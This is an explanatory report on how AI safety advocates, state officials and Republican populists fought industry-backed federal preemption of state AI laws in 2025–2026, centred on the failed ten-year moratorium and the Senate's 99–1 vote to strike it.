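# How AI safety advocates fought industry money and preemption in American politics, 2025–2026

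## The two sides and the means they use

In 2025 and 2026, American technology companies and their critics fought over which level of government should regulate artificial intelligence. Much of the industry wanted one national rule, preferably a light one, and asked the federal government to override the laws that states had begun to pass. Safety advocates, the groups and people who seek binding rules on advanced AI because of its risks, wanted Congress to leave the state laws alone, at least until it passed comparably strong rules. The fight began in Congress, then spread to the White House and the state capitols, and finally to election campaigns.

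The legal dispute is over preemption, which means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress has overridden the states on airline fares, food labels and car exhaust. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of such cases and found that Congress does not typically displace state law without supplying a federal rule in its place. They add that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating private actors there. A moratorium, in this dispute, is a ban of fixed length on states enforcing their own AI laws. It can block state rules without supplying federal ones, and much of the argument in 2025 was about that gap.

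### Why the rules came from the states

Congress has passed little AI legislation despite much discussion. Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) cites a Brennan Center for Justice count of 158 bills mentioning AI over two years, and reports that no comprehensive law resulted. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (September 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, but that a law might still take some time.

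State legislatures filled the gap. MultiState, a tracking firm, counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025 in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Most bills die, so these figures overstate how much states legislated. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, counts 136 enacted in 2025, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts 159 laws for the same year, presumably because it defines "AI law" differently.

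In 2024, 41 states passed 107 AI laws, according to the figures Fu and Phillips-Robins use. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual imagery, seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and sixteen set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado passed a comprehensive law, with duties for both developers and users of systems that make consequential decisions about housing, jobs, education or health care.

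Even fewer laws targeted frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Safety advocates cared most about these laws, and California's legislature was the first to pass one.

### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these systems for the ability to cause critical harm, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or help with biological weapons, and to build in safeguards. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a state Board of Frontier Models. It would have imposed a form of liability on developers, and OpenAI was among its opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August 2024, according to Engadget's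 *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Chamber of Commerce then urged the governor to veto it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by the danger of their use. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill, instead blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". We cannot establish Newsom's motives from his veto message alone. The companies got the veto they wanted after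 a campaign in which prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi took their side.

The industry's win, though, was limited to one bill in one state. Newsom rejected the view that California has no business regulating national-security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The industry had lost the argument over whether states may write such bills, and only Congress could bar every state from doing so.

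### From a "learning period" to a wish list

In May 2024, while SB 1047 was still moving through California's legislature, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation. His paper, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, called on Congress to block any new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms, and to preempt state and local laws that got in the way of a national market. The moratorium would have bound federal agencies too. Existing law on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection would have stayed in force, and Thierer conceded that states would need to keep authority over areas such as education, insurance and policing.

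Thierer cited as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from singling out internet commerce for tax, and a 2004 law that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. He thought both laws worked, but each covered a single narrow subject, whereas AI, as he wrote, touches almost every field.

In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force again floated preemption, paired with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, told a conference two months later that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an investigation of the moratorium's origins, reports both events and notes that Google and Amazon help fund R Street.

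Then the Trump administration asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan. It had received more than 8,700 comments by 18 March 2025, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. Four of the most influential respondents asked for preemption, each in a different form.

In OpenAI's submission, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership run by the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about risks and capabilities, and the government would test models on secure premises. In return, the companies would get help with federal contracts, threat intelligence, and protection from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane cited SB 1047 as an example of such a rule and noted that 781 AI bills were then pending in the states. He conceded in a footnote that preemption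 would take an act of Congress. Fortune (2025) observed that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier, and that most of the top AI firms had already promised the Biden administration much of what OpenAI was now offering. On that reading, the states would have lost their authority in exchange for very little.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models" and for a national framework centred on national security. Google's later *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* goes further, proposing frontier safety standards and yearly independent audits of developers' procedures, under a new oversight body.

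Meta used the loosest wording, calling for preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", a test that would have changed with the politics of the White House. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that most of Meta's submission was about the freedom to release models that anyone can download.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted a federal law that would override state restrictions on model development but let states continue to police harmful conduct within their borders. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, compare this with how the law treats computers, since many laws forbid using a computer to hurt people but none specifies how to build one.

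TechNet, a trade association, explicitly suggested a moratorium, as Thierer had the year before. The moratorium would have covered state laws about frontier model development until national standards existed. TechNet's members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic.

Amazon complained in its submission of a growing patchwork of state laws but did not ask for preemption, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic raised it. One technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger firms all wanted relief from state law but feared looking greedy if they asked outright. This claim rests on a single anonymous source and fits Anthropic badly, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later attacked the moratorium in print as "far too blunt an instrument". PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists Uber and JPMorgan Chase among the companies that asked for preemption, so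 the request was not confined to AI developers.

### The case for one national rule, and the reply

The economic argument for preemption is strongest when applied to model training. A frontier model is very expensive to build but cheap to serve to each additional customer, and customers in every state use the same one. Fu and Phillips-Robins, who think sweeping preemption is unnecessary for now, accept that the market is national, that uniform rules have real advantages in it, and that the federal government is building expertise in it. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that even a few states with differing rules on models could make it hard to offer products across state lines, slow development and send users to foreign suppliers.

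Small firms complain that differing state laws are hard to comply with. Some start-ups have no lawyer on staff, as Ramaswamy and colleagues point out. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), which puts the start-ups' case, says inconsistency among the laws is a bigger problem than any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Some Democrats also favor preemption. Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who signed his state's comprehensive law, later called on Congress to preempt laws like it and endorsed a moratorium, as Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*.

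Opponents reply that the laws differ, but that one state hardly ever requires what another forbids. When Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for an example of such a conflict, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that state bills contained 57 different definitions of AI, which is an inconsistency but not a conflict in this sense. Colorado's duty to keep hiring data does not conflict with Californians' right to have their data deleted, because the California law exempts data that another law requires a company to keep. Hayden adds that the patchwork is limited, since only 33 of the 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 contained rules specific to developers or deployers, and those came from only 12 states.

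This reply answers the objection that state laws contradict each other, but not the objection that differing laws are costly to follow. Companies usually cope by following the strictest law, which bothers people in Texas who do not want California writing their rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that this is a problem only if the outlier state's rule is bad and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. In September 2025 they found that only Colorado came close to meeting both conditions, and other states had declined to follow its lead, so the patchwork was still mostly a prediction.

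The two sides were also closer on principle than their slogans suggested. Peter Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, told S&P Global (2025) that one set of laws would be better than fifty, but that the moratorium wasn't offering that.

### The advocates and their allies

Four organisations recur on the safety side. The Center for AI Safety works on catastrophic risks from AI, and its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode, a group that grew out of youth activism and was then called Encode Justice, also co-sponsored the bill. The Future of Life Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, lobbied against the moratorium through Jason Van Beek, who had been a senior Senate aide for two decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, under its president Brad Carson, also lobbied Congress on the moratorium and concluded that freezing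 state laws "without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter".

These groups do not all want the same rules. Some proposals require only disclosure. Developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Others call for restraint, meaning rules that would slow, limit or halt the development of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute has argued for restraint since March 2023, when its open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Many bills fall in between. SB 1047 would have let development continue but required tests and safeguards, and an early version of New York's bill combined disclosure duties with a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of disaster. The difference matters a good deal in judging what the advocates later won, but it hardly mattered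 in the fight over preemption, because a broad moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing either kind of rule.

Most opponents of preemption had no particular interest in frontier models. The advocacy group Demand Progress organised a letter against the moratorium, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* describes the letter's more than 140 signatories as ranging from universities to labour unions. Child-safety campaigners stood to lose state laws on sexual imagery and chatbots. Artists feared losing laws that protect voices and likenesses. They were also in a dispute with the same companies over copyright, and more than 400 Hollywood figures signed an Action Plan comment against loosening copyright for AI training.

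On the right, the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation opposed the moratorium. A consultant to the opposition told Obsolete that Republican lawmakers who resisted it either disliked special treatment for large technology firms or were committed to states' rights. All these groups agreed that states should stay free to act, but they had no common view of what states should do, and some of them, including Hayden, would accept a carefully drafted federal law.

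### Money, and what industry power means

Both sides lobby and have built organisations to spend on elections. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but it must report its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without publicly naming its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit but not its donors. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is the largest super PAC network favouring light regulation. Its rival, Public First, consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and allied super PACs.

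This kind of spending began before either network existed. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News in 2025 that it was spending seven figures on ads supporting the moratorium.

Whether such spending amounts to power depends on its goal. Passing a law is hardest, since a preemption statute has to clear both chambers of Congress and the president. Stopping or weakening a law is easier, since one governor may be enough. Governors vetoed SB 1047 and a Virginia bill resembling Colorado's law. Texas cut its own version down heavily before passing it, and Colorado delayed its law, then scaled it back in 2026. Industry wanted outcomes like these, but that does not prove it caused them.

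According to the consultant who spoke to Obsolete, the preemption campaign was originally meant to make state legislators hesitate to spend effort on laws that Washington might soon void. The consultant judged that it had failed, since New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025 while the moratorium was still pending. Later figures are less clear about whether legislators were deterred. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 at the same point a year before. The number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29, though ten of the states without a new law were still in session. The states without new laws did not differ from the rest in any obvious way by party or by the federal broadband money they stood to lose. Lawmakers had also shifted towards child safety and data centres,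 two subjects that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had exempted from preemption. Brennen thinks federal pressure probably helped to steer them there, though both subjects would likely have drawn attention anyway.

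## The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws

The moratorium Thierer proposed in 2024 reached Congress in May 2025, when Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested it at a hearing. In the House, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year version into his committee's part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the package of tax and spending cuts that President Trump wanted passed by 4 July. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, the committee rejected an amendment from the Democrat Frank Pallone to remove the ban, then approved its part of the bill 29–24 on 14 May.

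The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, it would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that late changes limited the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The first change conceded little because almost all commercial software crosses state lines. The ban covered existing laws as well as new ones. Obsolete reported that Public Citizen, a consumer group, had found more than 200 laws that the ban would probably override.

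Few people outside the committee had noticed the ban. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, most of the opposition came after the House vote. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had. The bill had passed by one vote, so a no vote from her would have defeated it. IAPP reported that Guthrie later admitted "we didn't socialize it" well enough among House Republicans.

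### The broadband money

Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Republicans held only 53 seats, so they used reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, every provision in a reconciliation bill has to affect the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, judges whether each one does. A ban on state AI laws doesn't spend or raise money by itself, so Cruz had to attach it to a provision that did.

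Cruz tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which has $42.5 billion to give states for extending internet access. His committee's 5 June redraft, reprinted in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), amended the law behind the programme. Cruz offered states $500 million in new BEAD money on the condition that they comply with the ban, now renamed a "temporary pause".

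Commentators disagreed about the condition's scope. Inside Privacy, another Covington blog, said it covered only the additional money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz had proposed barring states that regulate AI from the entire $42 billion fund. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, thought the first redraft would still have bound every state, even those that took no money, and that a later revision probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk.

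Many insiders, including Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn of Texas, expected the parliamentarian to strike the provision. On Saturday 21 June she let it stay. Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute told Obsolete that the ruling shocked him and surprised senators too. He had assumed that the provision would fall under the Byrd rule without opponents having to defeat it themselves.

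Opponents then attacked Cruz's link between the pause and broadband funding, warning that states that kept their AI laws could lose their share of the full $42 billion. According to Axios, this brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. She reopened her decision on Thursday 26 June. News From The States reported that she ruled the next day that a narrower version could remain, under which the pause would bind only states that wanted the new $500 million.

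This narrowed the dispute without ending it. A few days later, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee offered an amendment, printed in full in the Congressional Record (2025), that required the Commerce Department to refuse any of the new money to a state that enforced its AI laws. If the state had already accepted some, the department could also "deobligate grant funds awarded" to it, which means cancelling grants already promised, and the clause did not limit the cancellation to the new money. Cruz's side could therefore accurately describe a voluntary offer of $500 million, and opponents could accurately warn that accepting it put a state's entire broadband grant at risk. Obsolete found that neither Cruz's committee factsheet nor the Abundance Institute's reply to worried governors mentioned the larger sum.

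Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, went further, claiming in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could force states to take the new money. He had to approve their broadband plans, she argued, and had just revoked some earlier approvals. The amendment does not expressly give him that power. Her claim was a prediction about how he would use his existing powers, and it was never tested.

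If the offer was voluntary, it was a poor one for any state with AI laws to protect. The amendment set aside $25 million for negotiating bulk purchasing deals, which left less than $10 million a state from the remaining $475 million, compared with an average of $850 million in existing BEAD money. California and New York, whose laws the industry most wanted to stop, could have declined. Poorer, rural and mostly Republican states would have been more tempted. Montana and New York were due similar BEAD sums, but Montana's equalled 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 per cent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, pointed out that in many states a governor could accept alone and bind the state for years after leaving office.

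Cruz had thus kept the ban alive by giving up much of what made it valuable to AI companies, but they still backed it. American Edge ran ads for the moratorium on cable television and online. Its recent ads featured American manufacturers, one of whom warned against letting China get the upper hand. A lobbyist acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was also pushing for the ban, according to a Financial Times report cited by Obsolete. But a tech lobbyist who opposed the ban told Obsolete that the provision was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies had preferred to work for smaller gains.

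### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Blackburn was the ban's most vocal Republican critic in the Senate. Nashville's music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and she had worked for years on online child safety. But she did not want to break with the Trump administration over its main bill, and in late June she tried two approaches at once. Obsolete cites a report of 26 June that she had delivered a letter, reportedly also signed by the Republicans Rand Paul and Josh Hawley, asking Majority Leader John Thune to remove the ban. The same day, Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) reported that she had privately offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions.

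On Sunday 29 June the two senators announced a deal along those lines. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico, reports that Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, which needed Cruz's cooperation to advance.

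The problem was the exemption's wording. Earlier drafts had already exempted "generally applicable" laws, those that apply to everyone and only incidentally to AI, such as a ban on fraud. The new text listed laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and rights over name, image and voice as examples. It also required that a law address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

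Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) explained in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, why this would probably defeat Blackburn's purpose. A comma separates the burden test from the list of examples, which suggests that the test applies to every item on the list. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies bear nearly all of its cost, so its burden on AI is disproportionate almost by definition and the law would lose its protection. Arnold and Bullock conceded that a court might read the clause differently, but they expected that companies could themselves sue to block enforcement, so Tennessee would have to defend the law in court either way.

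They also found that the compromise could protect some laws less than the previous draft, which had exempted generally applicable laws without a burden test. Under the new draft, a data protection or facial recognition law might lose the exemption it had a few days earlier.

The moratorium's supporters considered the wording harmless. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, argued that the deal simply added examples to an exemption that already covered consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls. This describes the list fairly, but the burden test was new and could take away the promised protection.

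Even a well-drafted exemption for generally applicable laws would not have protected laws on frontier models, because a statute like SB 1047 deliberately singles out AI developers. If Cruz and Blackburn had drafted the clause so that it clearly protected children and musicians, Blackburn might have kept to the deal, and any state that took the money would have lost the power to enforce frontier safety rules for five years.

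### Monday, 30 June

The Senate spent Monday on a "vote-a-rama", the back-to-back amendment votes held before a budget bill passes. That day a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asking them to strike the moratorium. The first four signatories were Common Sense Media (which campaigns on children and media), Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The others included the Future of Life Institute, the NAACP, Greenpeace, a teachers' union, the Institute for Family Studies and many groups fighting child abuse and trafficking.

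The groups made a case similar to Arnold and Bullock's. They wrote that many state laws on children and algorithms address problems that AI created, so these laws "burden AI systems by design" and would fail the test. They predicted that companies would use the vague standard to challenge nearly any state law. They also argued that the moratorium would leave in place the patchwork of state laws that the industry complained about, because states with AI laws would probably refuse the money.

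Cantwell's office circulated statements from other opponents. The Consumer Federation of America said the senators had made the provision worse for the public and better for AI companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Parents whose children had died after online harms had written to lawmakers the week before, and Republican governors and state attorneys general had been objecting for weeks.

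The populist right ran a separate campaign, which Nguyen reconstructed for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At eight on Monday morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. Bannon had assumed that Blackburn's deal settled the matter, but Davis told him that it was worse than the original and that they had to kill it. They spent the day attacking "AI amnesty" on air and urging viewers to call their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts.

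Bannon also phoned Blackburn that morning and promised his audience's support if she backed out. At about 6 p.m. he announced on air that she had. A Republican aide denied it, but at 8 p.m. Blackburn called the provision "not acceptable" in a statement, and an hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove it.

In the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Davis said he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Lutnick, Cruz and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. Lobbyists for the ban had hoped that Trump would endorse the compromise and give wavering Republicans cover. He was rumoured to be issuing a statement at one in the morning, but he never did. Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had privately called the deal "a terrific agreement". Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025)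 noted that Trump never said anything specific about it in public.

Cruz began speaking at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). He blamed "outside interests" for the deal's collapse and named China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader among its enemies, but not the Republican governors. Then he withdrew the compromise. Blackburn answered that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy or AI imitations of artists, while the states had acted. The amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell read in full, "Strike section 40012." Voting began at 4:09, and fifteen minutes later the chair announced 99 in favour and one against. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole and had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the roll call as Vote No. 363,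 under 30 June, because the Senate had not adjourned since Monday.

### What the number measures

The Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, but the margin probably overstates how much Republicans opposed it. Hours earlier, most of them had been expected to keep it in, and the 52 of 53 who voted to strike it included the senator who wrote it.

According to Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy and a supporter of the ban, Blackburn's reversal threw Senate Republicans into disorder just before the final vote on the budget bill. He said their leaders wanted a 100–0 result to reunite the party and to signal that the tally was not a real count of support. Tillis, who had played little part in the affair, cast the one dissenting vote. Chilson called the outcome a close win for the ban's opponents. *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, by Erwin, another supporter of the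 ban, also attributed the tally to an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill.

Both men had reason to play down a defeat, but the arithmetic supports their claim. All 47 Democrats and independents opposed the ban, and a tied vote defeats an amendment, so striking the ban required four Republican votes. Later that morning, amendments on aviation safety and on the White House budget office each won three Republican votes and failed 50–50.

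Before the deal, four Republican senators, including Blackburn, were vocally against the ban, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. That explains why Cruz was willing to compromise for her vote. When she left the deal on Monday evening, she, Hawley and Paul brought the opposition to 50. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (EPIC, 2025) confirms that Susan Collins of Maine then signed on to the amendment, which gave the opposition a majority of 51. The Congressional Record also lists Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a cosponsor but doesn't give the time she joined, so she may have done so once the result was clear. The declared opposition was therefore 51 or 52 votes. Two more Republicans, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott, had voiced concerns without committing themselves.

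The leaders had a strong motive to give way at that point, because one more Republican defection would have killed the budget bill. It passed at noon by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie and Collins, Paul and Tillis voting against it. Blackburn, Hawley and Murkowski all voted for the bill, but keeping the ban would have risked losing their votes.

The official transcript complicates one part of Chilson's story. Whatever the leaders had agreed among themselves, Cruz, the ban's sponsor, said that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" and proposed a voice vote, which would have recorded no names. Blackburn, who opposed the ban, demanded the roll call that produced the 99–1 count.

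Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and had opposed the moratorium, accepted Chilson's account of the staging but still thought support had collapsed. He reasoned that leaders arrange a unanimous vote when they know an issue is lost and want to keep their members from being blamed for the loss. Once a few senators had broken away, the others could only hurt themselves politically by defending the ban. This is plausible, and it is compatible with a close count on Monday night. Nobody can know how many Republicans would have held firm if Cruz had forced a real vote. Cruz believed the compromise would have "passed easily" had Blackburn stuck to it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, also thought it might have survived only hours before the vote.

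Although the vote was staged, it made the ban harder to restore. Opponents had feared that Thune would bring it back through a last "wraparound" amendment containing the leadership's priorities. After the roll call, he would have had to ask nearly every Republican to reverse a vote cast that same morning. The House could also have restored the ban, but it passed the Senate's version unchanged on 3 July, by 218 to 214.

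### How much of the win belongs to safety advocates

Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit. Van Beek, who had good reason to claim some of it for his own side, told her that events "basically went down the way Mike Davis and Steve Bannon describe". Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon talked her out of the deal. IAPP's analysis instead attributes her reversal to the letter from the 130 groups and to Cruz's refusal to remove the burden test.

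The order of events fits both explanations. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis at 9:55 p.m. on Sunday. On Monday, according to Transformer, advocacy groups showed it to Senate leaders while Bannon and Davis lobbied Blackburn's office. The legal argument gave her a respectable reason to abandon an agreement less than a day old, since the text did not do what she had been promised. The calls gave her some assurance that Trump's voters would not punish her for it. It can't be shown that either campaign would have succeeded without the other, and Blackburn had wanted the ban gone from the start.

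The safety groups' clearest contribution was organisational. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped lead the letter to Thune and Schumer, and the Future of Life Institute signed it and lobbied. The groups made their case without raising their main concern, catastrophic risk, which the letter never mentions. Blackburn and Cruz did not mention it on the Senate floor either, where the debate was about children, artists, China and "woke AI". Mowshowitz, who worries about catastrophe, remarked that hardly anyone had voiced that fear during the fight, and that the decisive opposition came from Republicans who distrusted large technology companies. Greene came closest to voicing it when she wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, but her main complaint was about states' rights.

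Mowshowitz thought this was a reasonable way to fight a bad bill, because opponents can fairly raise any sound objection, even if it isn't their main concern. He expected passing a good bill to be harder. Stopping the moratorium took a handful of Republicans with different grievances, none of whom had to endorse a rule for frontier models.

Thierer gave a similar explanation for his defeat, telling the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans had made the difference. That hostility helped the safety advocates in July 2025, but they had not created it and could not direct it.

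Blackburn's reversal frustrated the leaders of both commerce committees, and IAPP's analyst judged that it had made the Kids Online Safety Act, which the deal with Cruz was meant to help, much less likely to advance. Guthrie said of preemption, "We're still gonna work it," and Republicans in Congress tried again before the end of the year.

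## Attorneys general, state legislators and governors as allies

State officials objected almost at once to the moratorium, which would have taken powers away from them. By 14 May 2025, the day the House committee approved its part of the bill, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and staff of both parties, had written to Congress opposing the moratorium. NCSL (2025) argued that lawmakers need flexibility while AI's effects on privacy, fraud and jobs are still changing.

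### Four letters in 2025

On Friday 16 May 2025, 40 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and usually enforces its consumer protection law. Republicans from Tennessee and New Hampshire and Democrats from Colorado and Vermont led the letter. The signatories listed in the Tennessee Attorney General's Office's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) were 23 Democrats, 15 Republicans and two officials from US territories. They objected mainly that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* listed existing kinds of state law, including bans on AI-generated explicit images and campaign deepfakes, limits on AI spam calls,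 and duties to tell consumers when they are dealing with a machine.

State legislators followed on 3 June with 260 signatures from all 50 states. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The lead signatories were Brandon Guffey, a Republican who chairs a South Carolina committee on AI, and Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate. They warned that the ban would halt laws on matters from consumer transparency to protecting artists. They also reminded Congress that it had never dealt with online privacy or the harms of social media, so states might wait a long time for a federal AI law.

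On 27 June, when the dispute over broadband money was at its height, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led 17 of the 27 Republican governors in a letter asking Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson to strip the ban from a bill they otherwise praised. They cited Arkansas laws on copyright, personal likeness and explicit AI images, and a Utah law that requires companies to disclose when a customer is talking to an AI. They also objected that Congress was burying a large transfer of power in a budget bill without a public debate. The signatories listed in Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) include the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Thune and Johnson.

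The last of the four letters came on 25 November, after House leaders and President Trump had revived the ban for the annual defense bill. Thirty-six attorneys general signed it, led by those of New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah. *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, a review by the law firm Cohen Seglias, counted 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three signatories from territories. The National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, listed more threatened laws than the May coverage had, including bans on setting rents by algorithm and privacy laws that let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. New York's Letitia James told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal, that every state should be able to "enact and enforce its own AI regulations".

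Five Republican attorneys general, from Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia, signed in May but not in November. Idaho's joined in November. The missing signatures don't prove that the five changed their minds, and Cohen Seglias noted that Tim Griffin of Arkansas had praised the removal of the first ban. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, also signed in May but not in November, because he had more to say and wrote separately.

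### Who organised them

The safety advocates' role is clearest in the legislators' letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names five groups behind it: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Common Sense, the Transparency Coalition and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The almost even party split suggests that someone chose the signatories carefully. When the ban came back in November, Americans for Responsible Innovation published another letter from state lawmakers. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* breaks the signatories down into 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, which adds up to 280, not the 290 in the headline.

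The attorneys general and the governors needed much less help. The attorneys general's national association regularly circulates joint letters, and their letter went out three days before more than 140 civil rights and consumer groups sent one to Congress. The Republican Governors Association, the party's organisation for electing governors, itself published the governors' letter. Neither association credits a safety group with helping on the letters.

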